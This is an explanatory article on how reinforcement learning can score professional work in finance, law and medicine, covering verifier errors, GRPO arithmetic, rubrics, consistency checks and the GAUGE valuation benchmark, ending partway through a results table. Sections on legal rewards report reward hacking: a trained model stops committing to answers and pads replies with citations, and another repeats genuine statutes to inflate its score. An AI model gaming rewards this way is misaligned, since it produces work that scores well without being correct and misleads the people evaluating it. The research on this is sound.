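# Training AI on Finance, Law, Medicine and Consulting Tasks That Code Cannot Check

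## What reinforcement learning needs from a check on answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For large language models, it has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer program can do the scoring. No such program exists for much of the work that people pay professionals to do. Competent colleagues would accept several versions of an analyst's company valuation, a lawyer's opinion on a contract, a doctor's advice or a consultant's recommendation, and would reject many others, but code cannot tell which versions are acceptable. Anyone who wants to train a model on this work has to decide what counts as a good answer, and then find a way to turn that decision into numerical scores quickly and repeatedly.

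Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for producing answers to prompts. The policy generates each answer a fragment at a time, with some randomness, so asking it the same question sixteen times can produce sixteen different answers. Each answer then receives a number called a *reward*, and training makes answers with high rewards more probable. The reward doesn't include the reason for the score, so training reinforces a high-scoring answer even if it scored well for a bad reason.

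*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes the training run that made this recipe popular. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question. For mathematics questions, it had to put the final result inside a box, where a simple rule could find it and compare it with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler ran the submitted code against existing test cases. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each training step used 512 answers and the run lasted 10,400 steps, so it needed more than five million verdicts, far more than any panel of experts could deliver. DeepSeek kept neural reward models (networks that learn to predict a quality score) out of this part of the training because it had seen policies "hack" them, raising the reward without getting better at the task.

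Both of DeepSeek's methods are *executable checks*, which are programs that decide whether an answer is correct by running it or by comparing it with a known result. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He considers a task easy to verify when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the verdict closely tracks the solution's real quality. His "law" is a rule of thumb, not a measured relation, but it describes unit tests and answer keys well. Professional work falls short of these conditions, and although spending more money can make checks faster and more numerous, it can't so easily produce agreement about what a good answer is.

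### The valid set, and two ways to get it wrong

The *valid set* of a task is all the answers that competent professionals would accept. For a sum, that is one value in many notations. For a software bug, it is every change to the code that really fixes the bug, and two such changes may not share a line. A check tries to trace the edge of this set and can miss in either direction. A *false accept* credits an answer outside the valid set. A *false reject* refuses credit to an answer inside it. (The technical literature mostly calls them false positives and false negatives.)

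It is easy to build a check that looks sound but isn't. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate software through its screen interface, requires at minimum that a trainable task's check fail the starting state and pass the reference solution. This condition tests the check on only two cases. A check that rejected everything except the reference solution would meet it, even if other answers were also correct, so the *UI-Mate* pipeline adds a separate stage to assess whether the check captures the instruction.

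Checkers that compare mathematics answers with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers almost never credited a wrong answer but marked 14% of correct ones as wrong. The cause can be as trivial as formatting. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct answers without changing their mathematical meaning and tested them on four checker configurations, whose acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For one widely used configuration, whitespace and punctuation explained 93% of the failures; adding a full stop was enough to get a correct answer rejected. Xin also found a checker that accepted wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted any answer that was off by one.

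The evidence is less clear for code. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that unit tests mostly err by accepting incorrect code. *SWE-ABS* (2026) fits that view. It strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, and the new tests rejected 19.78% of 11,041 fixes that the original tests had passed. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that tests in the same benchmark also reject correct fixes. Of 138 problems that experienced engineers audited, 59.4% had material flaws in their tests or descriptions. In one, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so a correct fix that used another name failed.

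Differences in the samples explain much of this. *SWE-ABS* examined fixes that had passed, where only false accepts can occur. OpenAI examined problems that its model kept failing, where false rejects are likely to be common. The company Datacurve measured both kinds of error on 30 randomly drawn tasks from a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. The tests accepted wrong code 8.5% of the time and rejected correct code 24% of the time. The exact figures deserve some caution because Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark as better and used a language model to decide which code was correct.

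How could training work so well with checks this faulty? Part of the answer is that it tolerates random error. If a check errs without regard to what is in the answer, Gupta and Joshi explain, the useful signal shrinks roughly by the factor

*J* = 1 − (false accept rate) − (false reject rate).

A checker with 1% false accepts and 14% false rejects keeps about 85% of the signal. In one cited experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which left *J* at only 0.2. The policy still reached 72.02% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards, though another model collapsed when 30% were flipped. Errors that follow a pattern are more serious, because the policy can learn the pattern.

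### One false reject, worked through

The training method in *DeepSeek-R1* was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train an additional model, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer one should expect. GRPO does without it. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the yardstick. Each answer gets an *advantage*:

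advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes the text of that answer more probable next time, and a negative one makes it less probable. (The full method also limits how far the policy can move at each step.)

Suppose a policy is asked how likely a fair die is to land on an even number, and it returns four answers: 1/2, 0.5, 1/3 and 2/3. The first two are correct, but the checker only accepts the exact string "1/2", so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The normalized reward for "1/2" is (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73. For each of the others, including the correct 0.5, it is (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58.

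| Answer | In the valid set? | Reward from the strict key | Advantage | Reward from a correct check | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | yes | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| 1/3 | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| 2/3 | no | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1 |

Under the strict key, training discourages "0.5" as much as it discourages the two wrong answers. It also pushes "1/2" harder than a correct check would, because the measured success rate is lower than the true one. If the policy had written its two valid answers as "0.5" and "50%", all four rewards would have been zero, every reward would have equaled the average, and the policy would have learned nothing from the group. The same arithmetic applies when the checker accepts a wrong answer. If it credited 1/3 along with both valid answers, the rewards would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the wrong answer would receive the same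 +0.58 as the right ones.

In mathematics, a false reject of this kind usually does little harm, because the rejected answer and the accepted one mean the same thing. The policy learns to write fractions, and its arithmetic is no worse. Gupta and Joshi mention a policy that began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected English. False rejects can still hold back training. Gupta and Joshi report that *TinyV* (2025), which sends rejected answers to a small language model for a second check, added 2.6 to 2.8 points to the trained policy's scores. In finance, two company valuations can differ in substance and both be defensible, for example when one assumes 4% growth and the other 6%. An answer key built from one of them trains the policy away from a legitimate professional opinion, because the formula treats the other valuation just as it treated the decimal.

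### Whether the task has an answer

In the problems described so far, the task was sound and only the check was at fault, but the task itself can also be flawed. A task is well posed if the available evidence supports an answer to it. This is separate from whether a given answer belongs in the valid set, and improving the check doesn't fix a task that isn't well posed.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, make a similar distinction between *task validity*, meaning that a task should be solvable only by an agent with the ability being tested, and *outcome validity*, meaning that a positive result indicates success. One benchmark they examined includes airline requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A dummy agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks.

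More often, the task is impossible. In another case from OpenAI's audit, the task described one bug, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that such tasks penalize an agent for the benchmark's defects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. Its categories divide into faults in the task (underspecified and misleading prompts) and faults in the check (overly strict tests and tests that cover too little).

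Professional questions are even easier to pose badly. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about SouthState, an American bank that raised its allowance for credit losses (the money it sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay) by 33% between December 2024 and June 2025. Total loans grew by 39.42% over the same period, so the allowance fell from 1.3724% to 1.3139% of loans. According to the reference analysis, the increase alone is not evidence of higher losses in the portfolio. The question leads to that single conclusion only because it includes instructions to allow for loan growth and for the mix of acquired and existing loans. Without them, a careful analyst could reasonably ask which comparison the client had in mind.

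Chen and colleagues put the two questions to separate reviewers, both of them language models. One is given only what the solver will see, and checks whether the question makes professional sense, has a unique answer and can be answered from the information available at the time. The other is given the question, the reference analysis and the grading scheme, and checks that they agree and that the scheme accepts reasonable alternatives, such as amounts in millions instead of thousands. On first review, 22% of the finance tasks and 7% of the law tasks failed the check of the question. The reviewer of the grading sent back 47% and 38%. The pipeline had designed these tasks to be checkable from the start, so tasks taken from ordinary office work would presumably fail more often.

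### What good answers can disagree about

Four typical requests give an idea of what the valid set looks like outside mathematics.

*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an analyst estimates what a company's shares are worth. The analyst rebuilds the company's financial statements from its reported history, projects them several years ahead, and discounts the projected cash to its value today at a rate that reflects the risk. This takes an expert 8 to 10 hours. Some of the work has one right answer, because the historical figures must match the source and the balance sheet must balance. But competent analysts can differ on revenue growth, profit margins, the discount rate and the final price per share. Small differences in the inputs can change the valuation substantially. For example, a business that will pay out $100 million next year, with payouts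 growing 2% annually forever, is worth $1.67 billion at a discount rate of 8% and $1.43 billion at 9%.

A company asks its lawyer whether it can stop a departing engineer from joining a competitor. A memo that cites a repealed statute or an invented case is wrong. But two lawyers could write good memos that rely on different precedents, interpret an unsettled point differently, or disagree about whether the company is likely to win. One lawyer might recommend going to court and the other negotiating a settlement, because they weigh the client's willingness to litigate differently.

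Suppose a parent writes that a two-year-old has had a fever since last night. The reply must not recommend a dangerous dose of medicine or overlook a sign of emergency. Beyond that, one doctor would first ask about drinking, breathing and rashes, and another would list the warning signs straight away. They may also disagree on whether the child should see someone today or can wait until tomorrow.

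When a kitchen appliance manufacturer asks a consultant whether to enter the Brazilian market, "yes" and "no" can both be valid answers if each follows from a fair reading of the evidence. Good answers can also differ in their demand estimates, their timing, and whether they recommend a local partner or a subsidiary. The company will follow only one recommendation, so it will never learn how the others would have turned out.

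Each of these requests has some answers that nearly any professional would reject and some parts that a program could verify. The rest is harder to grade. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early way to divide the grading. Rules graded whatever they could, while a trained reward model compared free-form answers with a reference and also scored work that had no definitive answer, such as creative writing. More recent work relies on rubrics and judges. A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria for one task, each of which an answer either meets or doesn't. A *judge*, which many papers call a verifier, is a language model that grades answers. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, points to HealthBench, a medical benchmark in which physicians wrote separate criteria for each patient conversation and a language model applies them.

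Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, note that an ordinary answer key is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion that has a weight of one and that a program can test. This is mathematically true, and GRPO can use a rubric score as its reward without modification. But a mathematics problem comes with its criterion, while somebody has to choose the criteria and weights for the parent's question about the fever, and another doctor might have chosen differently.

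## Why consistency rules cannot decide whether professional work is right

A *consistency check* is a coded rule that tests whether the parts of an answer agree with each other or with a source. Such rules appeal to people who want to train models on professional work because they run in milliseconds and need no answer key. For example, a program can reject a balance sheet whose two sides have different totals, even with no other information about the company.

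Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one. A correct balance sheet must balance, but many incorrect ones balance too. Suppose a company borrows $1 million and its bookkeeper records the money as sales. Cash goes up by $1 million on one side of the sheet. On the other side, debts should go up by the same amount, but owners' equity goes up instead. The sheet still balances, even though the company has reported $1 million of revenue that it never earned.

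An answer key taken from one expert's valuation errs mostly by rejecting valid answers. A well-written consistency check passes every valid answer, but it also passes a great many invalid ones.

### What code can check

Accounting has the most rules of this sort, but law, medicine and consulting each have some. Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, sets out relationships that a company's accounts should satisfy: line items add up to their subtotals, the cash at the end of the cash flow statement equals the cash on the balance sheet, and last year's closing balances are this year's opening ones. Loan contracts also allow some checks, and *FormaFin* (2026) uses a solver to prove whether two formulas for the same loan condition are equivalent.

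| Work | What code can check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company valuation | The balance sheet balances, cash agrees across statements, and the formulas produce the stated price | Whether the growth, margins and discount rate are reasonable |
| Legal memo | The cited case or statute exists, and the quotation matches the official text | Whether the authority supports the argument, and whether the client should sue |
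| Reply to the parent of a feverish child | The dose is within the range in a table for the child's weight | Whether the child needs medicine, a doctor or neither |
| Slides on entering a market | Totals agree from slide to slide, and market shares add up to 100% | Whether the demand estimate is credible and supports the recommendation |

A consistency rule is a necessary condition for correct work only if it allows for every legitimate exception. Three equal market shares, rounded to whole numbers, add up to 99%, so a rule requiring exactly 100% would reject them. Panda's list includes the rule that net income should equal the change in retained earnings, the profits a company has kept. A company that earns $10 million and pays out $4 million in dividends adds only $6 million to retained earnings, so a checker that ignores dividends would reject its correct accounts. Panda gave language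 models a checklist of such relationships and asked them to look for errors in accounts drawn from 43 large American companies. In nine of the 14 complete runs, the model reported errors in 95% to 100% of the accounts that had none.

*FinBalance* (2026) can catch mistakes like the loan that the bookkeeper recorded as sales. Code applies the model's bookkeeping entries to the opening balances and compares the resulting balance sheet with the correct one. The correct balance sheet is known because the company is fictional and another program generated all its documents from a specification that people wrote.

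### Three valuations that all pass

Analysts often use a short formula to value a business that they expect to grow steadily forever:

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

Suppose three analysts agree that a business will generate $100 million next year, but disagree slightly about the two rates.

| Discount rate | Growth rate | Calculation | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
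| 9% | 2% | 100 ÷ 0.07 | 1,429 |
| 9% | 3% | 100 ÷ 0.06 | 1,667 |
| 8% | 3% | 100 ÷ 0.05 | 2,000 |

A program can confirm that each analyst subtracted and divided correctly, that the discount rate is higher than the growth rate, as the formula requires, and that the summary gives the same figure as the spreadsheet. All three valuations pass, although the highest is 40% above the lowest. An owner offered $1.7 billion would refuse if they believed the $2 billion valuation and sell if they believed either of the others. Differences of this size are common. Lu and colleagues found that professional analysts valuing the same company often disagree by more than a percentage point on the discount rate alone.

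A discount rate of 8% and a growth rate of 7.5% would also pass, and give a value of $20 billion. Few professionals would defend that figure, since a business growing at 7.5% a year forever would eventually outgrow the economy. A programmer could add a rule against growth above 4%, probably a sensible one, but it would be based on the programmer's opinion about long-run growth rather than on arithmetic.

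If these checks were the whole reward, all four valuations would earn the same score, and the policy would learn nothing about choosing the rates. If the reward also included something that differed among them, such as the length of the explanation, that difference would determine which valuation the policy learned to produce.

### Rewarding the look of legal work

The crudest coded rules just count things. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used such counts as the reward to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 16 yes-or-no tasks from LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations (weight 1.0), legal terms (0.7) and words (0.3). They measured each count against the untrained model's average and capped it at three standard deviations. The reward did not depend on whether the reply was right, or even on whether it contained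 an answer.

Sahoo and Shenk prove that, under this reward, a policy that never commits to an answer scores at least as well as any policy whose text has the same surface features, because the final line earns nothing. They assume that the policy can write equally long, citation-filled text whether or not it ends with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The policy that never answers also scores strictly better than one that sometimes replies with only "Answer: Yes", because short replies earn less. The proof doesn't show that a policy has to stop answering, since one that wrote the same long text and then answered would tie.

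In the experiment, the policy almost stopped answering. The share of its replies to 320 test questions that contained a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% before training to 10.9% after. Accuracy, counting missing answers as failures, fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The average reply grew from 107 words to 193, and citations rose from 0.06 per reply to 0.61. On one question about a consumer contract, the untrained model correctly replied "Answer: Yes", while the trained model wrote 203 words explaining the clause without answering.

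The limit on reply length may be part of the cause. The experiment cut off every reply at 256 tokens (words or fragments of words), and the instructions told the model to put its answer last. Longer text earned more reward up to about 308 words, more than fits in 256 tokens. Replies averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many may have been cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk say they cannot yet separate this effect from a learned preference for not committing to an answer. They regard both as *reward hacking*, a problem that DeepSeek had also seen with neural reward models.

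It's also unclear whether the model became worse at law. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but the 65.7% is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, it answered five questions and got one right. All of these results come from a single training run.

Sahoo and Shenk wrote a format check that accepts a case name if each party's name has at least three letters. On the smaller test set, their software extracted 12 case names from the trained model's replies, and all 12 passed. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times. "Bowers v. Hardy" looks like a garbled version of *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a real decision of the US Supreme Court. Other odd names may refer to real cases, because the software kept only one word for each party. For example, "Shoe v. Washington" is probably *International Shoe v. Washington*. Only a search of a case database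 can establish which names refer to real cases.

Sahoo and Shenk propose three repairs, with estimates from this one run of how strong they would need to be:

- Add a reward for correct answers. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under the original reward and a typical reply late in training about 1.0, so the bonus would have to be more than about 2 before a short correct answer could compete.
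- Subtract at least 0.5 for a reply with no answer. They would also ask for the answer first and stop rewarding length before the reply reaches the limit.
- Count only citations that appear in a database of real cases.

The bonus requires someone to know the correct answer. Sahoo and Shenk knew it for these yes-or-no questions, but nobody has an answer key for advice on whether to sue. The penalty doesn't require an answer key, but a model can avoid it by guessing. Counting only real citations looks like the safest of the three, and another group has tested something very similar.

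### Rewarding citations that are real

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for citing Chinese statutes that exist. For each citation in the model's reasoning, a checker extracts the statute's name, its number and the text the model attributes to it, then searches a database for the real statute with the most similar text. The citation counts as genuine if the number matches, the name is an accepted one, and the quoted words appear in the official text. The reward is the fraction of citations that are genuine, or zero if the model cites no statutes.

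The researchers compared three versions of the same model on a fixed set of Chinese court cases. The first learned only by imitating worked examples. The second also went through reinforcement learning with GRPO, with the citation reward on throughout. The third used the same rewards with the researchers' own method, LABPO, which can switch the citation reward off. The second and third versions also received rewards for the legal task itself. In the table, the task score measures how well the model applies the statutes relevant to the case.

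| Training | Task score | Citation reward | Citations per answer | Mentions of each correct, relevant statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.667 | 0.542 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| GRPO, citation reward always on | 0.669 | 0.934 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
| LABPO | 0.681 | 0.761 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

With the citation reward always on, the policy learned to repeat itself. An answer that cites two genuine statutes and one invented one gets a reward of 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. If the policy mentions one of the genuine statutes nine more times, the reward rises to 11 ÷ 12, or 0.92, even though the invented statute is still there and the legal analysis is the same.

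This failure is more instructive than the one in *Better Call Reward* because it could have happened even if the checker had judged every citation correctly. The mistake was treating the share of genuine citations as a measure of legal quality. Counting each statute only once would stop the repetition, but a model could still pad its answers with real but irrelevant statutes.

LABPO (Lifecycle-Aware Backtrackable Policy Optimization) uses rules like this one as temporary aids. It keeps *primary* rewards, which match the measures in the final evaluation, on throughout training and applies *auxiliary* rewards one at a time. The full system has six auxiliary rewards, covering matters such as output format, writing style and the authenticity of statutes. A language model scores two of them. LABPO tests the policy at regular intervals on a separate set of cases. If the best score has not improved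 by a minimum amount over several tests, LABPO switches off the current auxiliary reward, restores the best earlier version of the policy and moves on to the next reward.

In the group's main experiments, the imitation-trained model averaged 0.7667 across the tasks of a Chinese legal benchmark. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 0.7684 with only the primary rewards, 0.7671 with all six auxiliary rewards added at once, and 0.7786 with LABPO. These differences are small. In a separate test, changing the order of the six rewards moved the average by up to 0.0064. The gain from LABPO is larger than that, but the drop from adding all six rewards at once is smaller.

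LABPO can detect when a rule has stopped helping because it tests against cases with known outcomes. Someone training a model to give strategic legal advice would first have to get experts to grade a set of test cases.

### A reward for consistent legal reasoning

A more elaborate design tests whether the steps of a legal argument fit together. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, train models to predict the outcomes of Chinese criminal cases. The policy summarizes the facts, identifies the articles of law that apply, names the charge and proposes a sentence. The reward for this in JPO (Juris Policy Optimization) is

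reward = 0.75 × legal accuracy + 0.0625 × structure + 0.1875 × consistency

The accuracy part mostly compares the articles, charge and sentence with those in the court's actual judgment. The structure part checks that all four steps are present and not too short. The consistency part is the average of three scores:

- *Facts to articles.* A simple statistical model, trained on past cases, estimates how likely the cited articles are given the words in the description of the facts.
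- *Articles to charge.* A table gives 2 points if an article directly governs the charge, 1 if it is indirectly relevant and 0 otherwise.
- *Charge to sentence.* The score is highest when the proposed sentence is the average one for that charge in the training data, and it falls as the sentence moves away from the average.

A sentence can be right without earning a high sentencing score. One that is two standard deviations from the average earns about 14% of the maximum, even though the facts of an unusual case may justify it. When the court did impose an unusual sentence, the accuracy part of the reward favors that sentence, and it has much more weight than the sentencing score.

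Kang and colleagues call their rewards "computable proxies" and say that these don't capture why particular facts satisfy a statute or why a neighboring charge doesn't apply. But they do claim that the proxies track the quality of the reasoning. Three legal experts rated the reasoning steps in 800 cases without knowing which model had produced them. The correlations between the automatic scores and the experts' ratings ranged from 0.64 to 0.72, where 1 would mean that both ranked the answers identically. The sentencing score had the lowest correlation.

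Removing the consistency part and training again gives better evidence. On one small model, the score for closeness to the court's sentence fell from 0.536 to 0.481, and the score for naming the right charge fell from 0.921 to 0.908. The courts' judgments don't depend on JPO's rules, so the rules did help the policy agree with an independent standard, especially in sentencing.

Kang and colleagues also asked legal collaborators to change one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. A model trained with JPO changed its answer in the legally expected direction in 83% of cases and failed to do so in the other 17%. A version trained only by imitation succeeded in 61%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the consistency rules.

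The remaining errors are mostly ones that such rules miss. Only 8.9% involved formatting, while 21.6% were confusions between similar charges. A model that mistakes a robbery for a theft can cite the article on theft, name theft as the charge and propose an average sentence for theft. It would then get perfect scores for matching the charge to the articles and the sentence to the charge. The third score, for matching the articles to the facts, relies on word statistics and may also miss the error, because similar crimes tend to have similar descriptions.

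JPO does better than a reward based only on surface features, largely because three-quarters of its reward is for accuracy, which it measures mainly against court decisions. There is no equivalent decision against which to check an analyst's valuation or a consultant's recommendation.

### Coded checks as gates and as parts of a reward

Coded checks are still useful. A memo that cites an invented statute is defective however well it reads, and a program can catch the false citation faster and more reliably than a busy lawyer can. How much a check helps in training depends largely on how it is built into the reward.

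If a check adds points, the policy can fail it and make up the points elsewhere, or raise its score by producing more of whatever the check counts. A *gate* caps the reward or sets it to zero when the answer fails, and adds nothing when the answer passes. Suppose the statute experiment had used a gate requiring every citation to be genuine. Twelve genuine citations would then earn no more than three would, and one invented statute would fail the answer no matter how often the policy repeated the genuine ones. The policy could still pass by citing nothing, so the gate would also have to require at least one authority. Lu and colleagues use gates to grade valuations, so an unbalanced balance sheet caps the score however good the rest of the work is.

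Designers can also split the grading between code and a language model. *Unilaw-R1* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for multiple-choice law questions. Code checks the chosen answer and the format, while a language model rates the legal reasoning from 0 to 2. The answer has a weight of 0.9, and the format and reasoning have weights of 0.1 each, so the score depends mostly on whether the answer matches the key.

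The *QianfanHuijin Technical Report* (2026), on a family of financial models from the Chinese company Baidu, describes a two-part checker for work without an answer key. One example is commentary on a company's financial report. Code compares the numbers in the commentary with figures that Baidu's system has already extracted from the report. It also enforces trade conventions, such as writing "pct" instead of a percent sign for year-on-year changes. A language model then penalizes claims that the source doesn't support, checks that the paragraphs cover the expected themes, such as profitability and outlook, and scores the style.

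This is a reasonable division of labor, but the evidence for it is indirect. Baidu's published test of its training stages used a benchmark of financial calculations, where the answers are known. Its smaller model's score rose from 62.23 to 82.60 after two stages of reinforcement learning, one on reasoning and one on using tools. The report includes no comparable test for commentary.

The coded part can check whether the numbers in a commentary are right, but not whether they are the ones a reader needs. A commentary could give the correct revenue and profit but leave out a large debt due in six months, and every figure would still match the source. When Baidu prepared the training data, it had financial experts settle the answers for subjective tasks, such as report commentary.

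## Company valuations: grading one analyst against another

Finance benchmarks often score a model's valuation of a company by how close it comes to one expert's. This is reasonable if competent experts usually arrive at similar figures. To test this, Lu and colleagues graded one professional's valuation against another's for the same company, and most of the professionals failed. The group then built GAUGE, a benchmark that grades the disputed parts of a valuation in other ways.

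### Where the numbers come from

Analysts build a discounted-cash-flow model, or DCF, by projecting a company's cash flows and discounting them to today's value. For the years after the forecast, they add a *terminal value*, often using the perpetuity formula. They then subtract debt, add spare cash and divide by the number of shares. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet building, notes that skipping a step still produces a reasonable-looking number.

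The discount rate is normally the weighted average cost of capital, or WACC, which is the return that the company's shareholders and lenders require, weighted by how much of the funding each group provides:

WACC = equity share × cost of equity + debt share × after-tax cost of debt

In one GAUGE workbook, an AI agent valued the manufacturer Emerson Electric. It assumed 85.4% equity at a cost of 9.75% and 14.6% debt at 3.6%, which gives a WACC of 8.85%.

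Lenders state the interest they want, but nobody can look up the cost of equity. Most analysts estimate it with the capital asset pricing model (CAPM):

cost of equity = risk-free rate + beta × equity risk premium

The risk-free rate is roughly what a safe government bond pays. Beta measures how strongly the company's shares move with the market, and the equity risk premium is the extra return investors want for holding shares at all. With a risk-free rate of 4.25%, a beta of 1.1 and a premium of 5%, the cost of equity is 9.75%. If a second analyst uses a beta of 1.3 and a premium of 5.5%, the cost of equity becomes 11.4%, and Emerson's WACC rises from 8.85% to 10.26%.

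Two analysts can value the same company differently without either making a mistake. According to *Resolving Estimation Ambiguity* (2024), a study of stock analysts' valuation models, analysts use the same capital asset pricing model (CAPM) but estimate it over different periods of past data and assume different premiums. The resulting disagreement about discount rates explains as much of the variation in valuations as disagreement about future cash flows does.

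### The professionals' grades

Lu and colleagues licensed 1,001 valuation workbooks that practicing analysts had built for commercial work. The collection included two or three independent workbooks for each of 65 companies. The researchers compared up to nine quantities in each pair, including next year's revenue, the weighted average cost of capital (WACC) and its inputs, and the final share price. Two figures agreed if they were within a set tolerance, such as 5% for revenue, 10% for the share price and half a percentage point for WACC. A workbook's score was the fraction of its figures that agreed with those in the other workbook, which served as the answer key.

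Each workbook in a pair served once as the answer key, so every pair produced two comparisons. In 108 of these, the workbooks shared at least three quantities. The median score was 0.33, and 92.6% of scores were below 0.70.

| Quantity | Agreement at the standard tolerance | At three times the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | 66% | 90% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | 60% |
| Equity risk premium | 42% | 81% |
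| Tax rate | 32% | 66% |
| Beta | 27% | 67% |
| Long-run growth | 27% | 47% |
| Share price | 24% | 53% |
| WACC | 13% | 56% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that analysts agree less the more a quantity depends on judgment rather than observation. The ends of the table support this, but the order in the middle depends on the tolerances. Revenue ranks second at the standard tolerance and fifth at three times that tolerance.

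Quadrupling the standard tolerances raises the median score to 0.80, but a third of the comparisons still score below 0.70. The test then accepts any share price within 40% of the key. If the key is $100, both $60 and $140 pass, although with the stock trading at $90, an investor would sell based on the first valuation and buy based on the second. The accepted range also depends on which analyst supplied the key, so a price of $135 passes against a key of $100 but fails against a key of $80.

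Two analysts may disagree partly because they worked in different years or for different purposes. But when Lu and colleagues kept only workbooks built from the same year's accounts, the median score was still 0.33, and the two prices did not agree within 10% in any of the 14 price comparisons. The price results for the whole audit come from only 17 pairs of workbooks, so the typical gap of 25% is uncertain. The main finding, that a single analyst's work is a poor answer key for another's, is very unlikely to be due to chance in the sample.

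### Checks, gates, ranges and a judge

In GAUGE, an agent must value a company from three years of its accounts. It has 30 minutes, without internet access, to produce a spreadsheet with formulas, a short investment memo and a file listing the source of each assumption. The benchmark has 196 such tasks, each with up to 56 graded items. Each item earns 0 points for a fail, 60 for a pass or 100 for excellent work, and the average excludes items that don't apply to the company.

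Coded checks grade 29 of the items, including the usual accounting rules and whether the forecasts are live formulas. Under the published rules, a coded item can only fail or pass, because a requirement such as balancing the balance sheet is either met or not.

**Gates** cap the total score at between 35 and 60 points for eight faults that make the financial model unusable. One agent's workbook on the telecommunications company Verizon passed 24 of its 25 scored items and would have earned 69.6, but a gate reduced its score to 40 because its balance sheet was off by more than 21% of total assets in every forecast year. The workbook's own tab of checks displayed "FAIL" for all five years. When Lu and colleagues replaced the capped scores with simple averages, 11 of the 276 pairwise rankings of agents flipped, and ten of those flips favored the agent that triggered more gates.

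**Ranges** replace the answer key for WACC. GAUGE gives full marks in the overlap of two ranges:

full marks = (10th to 90th percentile of WACCs in the industry) ∩ (reference analyst's WACC ± 3.74 points)

The reference analyst is the one whose workbook the task came from. The 3.74-point figure comes from the audit, where only one pair in ten differed by more. A WACC outside the overlap still passes if it is within half the overlap's width of the nearest edge.

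Suppose the industry range for WACC is 7.5% to 11% and the reference analyst used 7%. The second range is then 3.26% to 10.74%, and the two ranges overlap from 7.5% to 10.74%. A WACC of 9% falls within the overlap and earns full marks. The pass range extends 1.62 points beyond the overlap on either side, so 12% and the reference analyst's own 7% would earn only a pass, and 13% would fail.

GAUGE makes the case against grading by one analyst, but two of its three other numerical items still compare answers with a single reference. One compares the valuation with the company's earnings and gives full marks for ratios within 20% of the reference analyst's, a stricter standard than the 25% by which two professionals' prices typically differed. Another gives full marks for a forecast profit margin within 1.5 percentage points, or 8%, of a single hidden reference. The third only tests whether the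 forecast margins of the company's divisions differ from one another.

A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, grades the 23 items that require reading and interpretation. It votes five times on each, and a tie goes to the lower grade. For the Emerson valuation, all five votes were for top marks on the memo's testable claims and zero on the table showing how the share price responds to changes in the assumptions. The criterion for the table required varying an assumption about the business, such as sales volume, but the agent varied only the discount rate and long-run growth.

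### How well the grading works

Lu and colleagues tested the industry ranges on companies they had not used to calculate the ranges. They also shifted the professionals' real figures by multiples of the typical disagreement between two analysts, which is 1.47 percentage points for WACC, and checked whether the altered figures fell outside the ranges.

| Values tested | Accepted, all six assumptions | Accepted, WACC only |
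|---|---|---|
| Professionals' real values | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Shifted by one unit | 63.2% | 71.0% |
| Shifted by two units | 33.9% | 42.1% |
| Shifted by three units | 14.6% | 19.6% |

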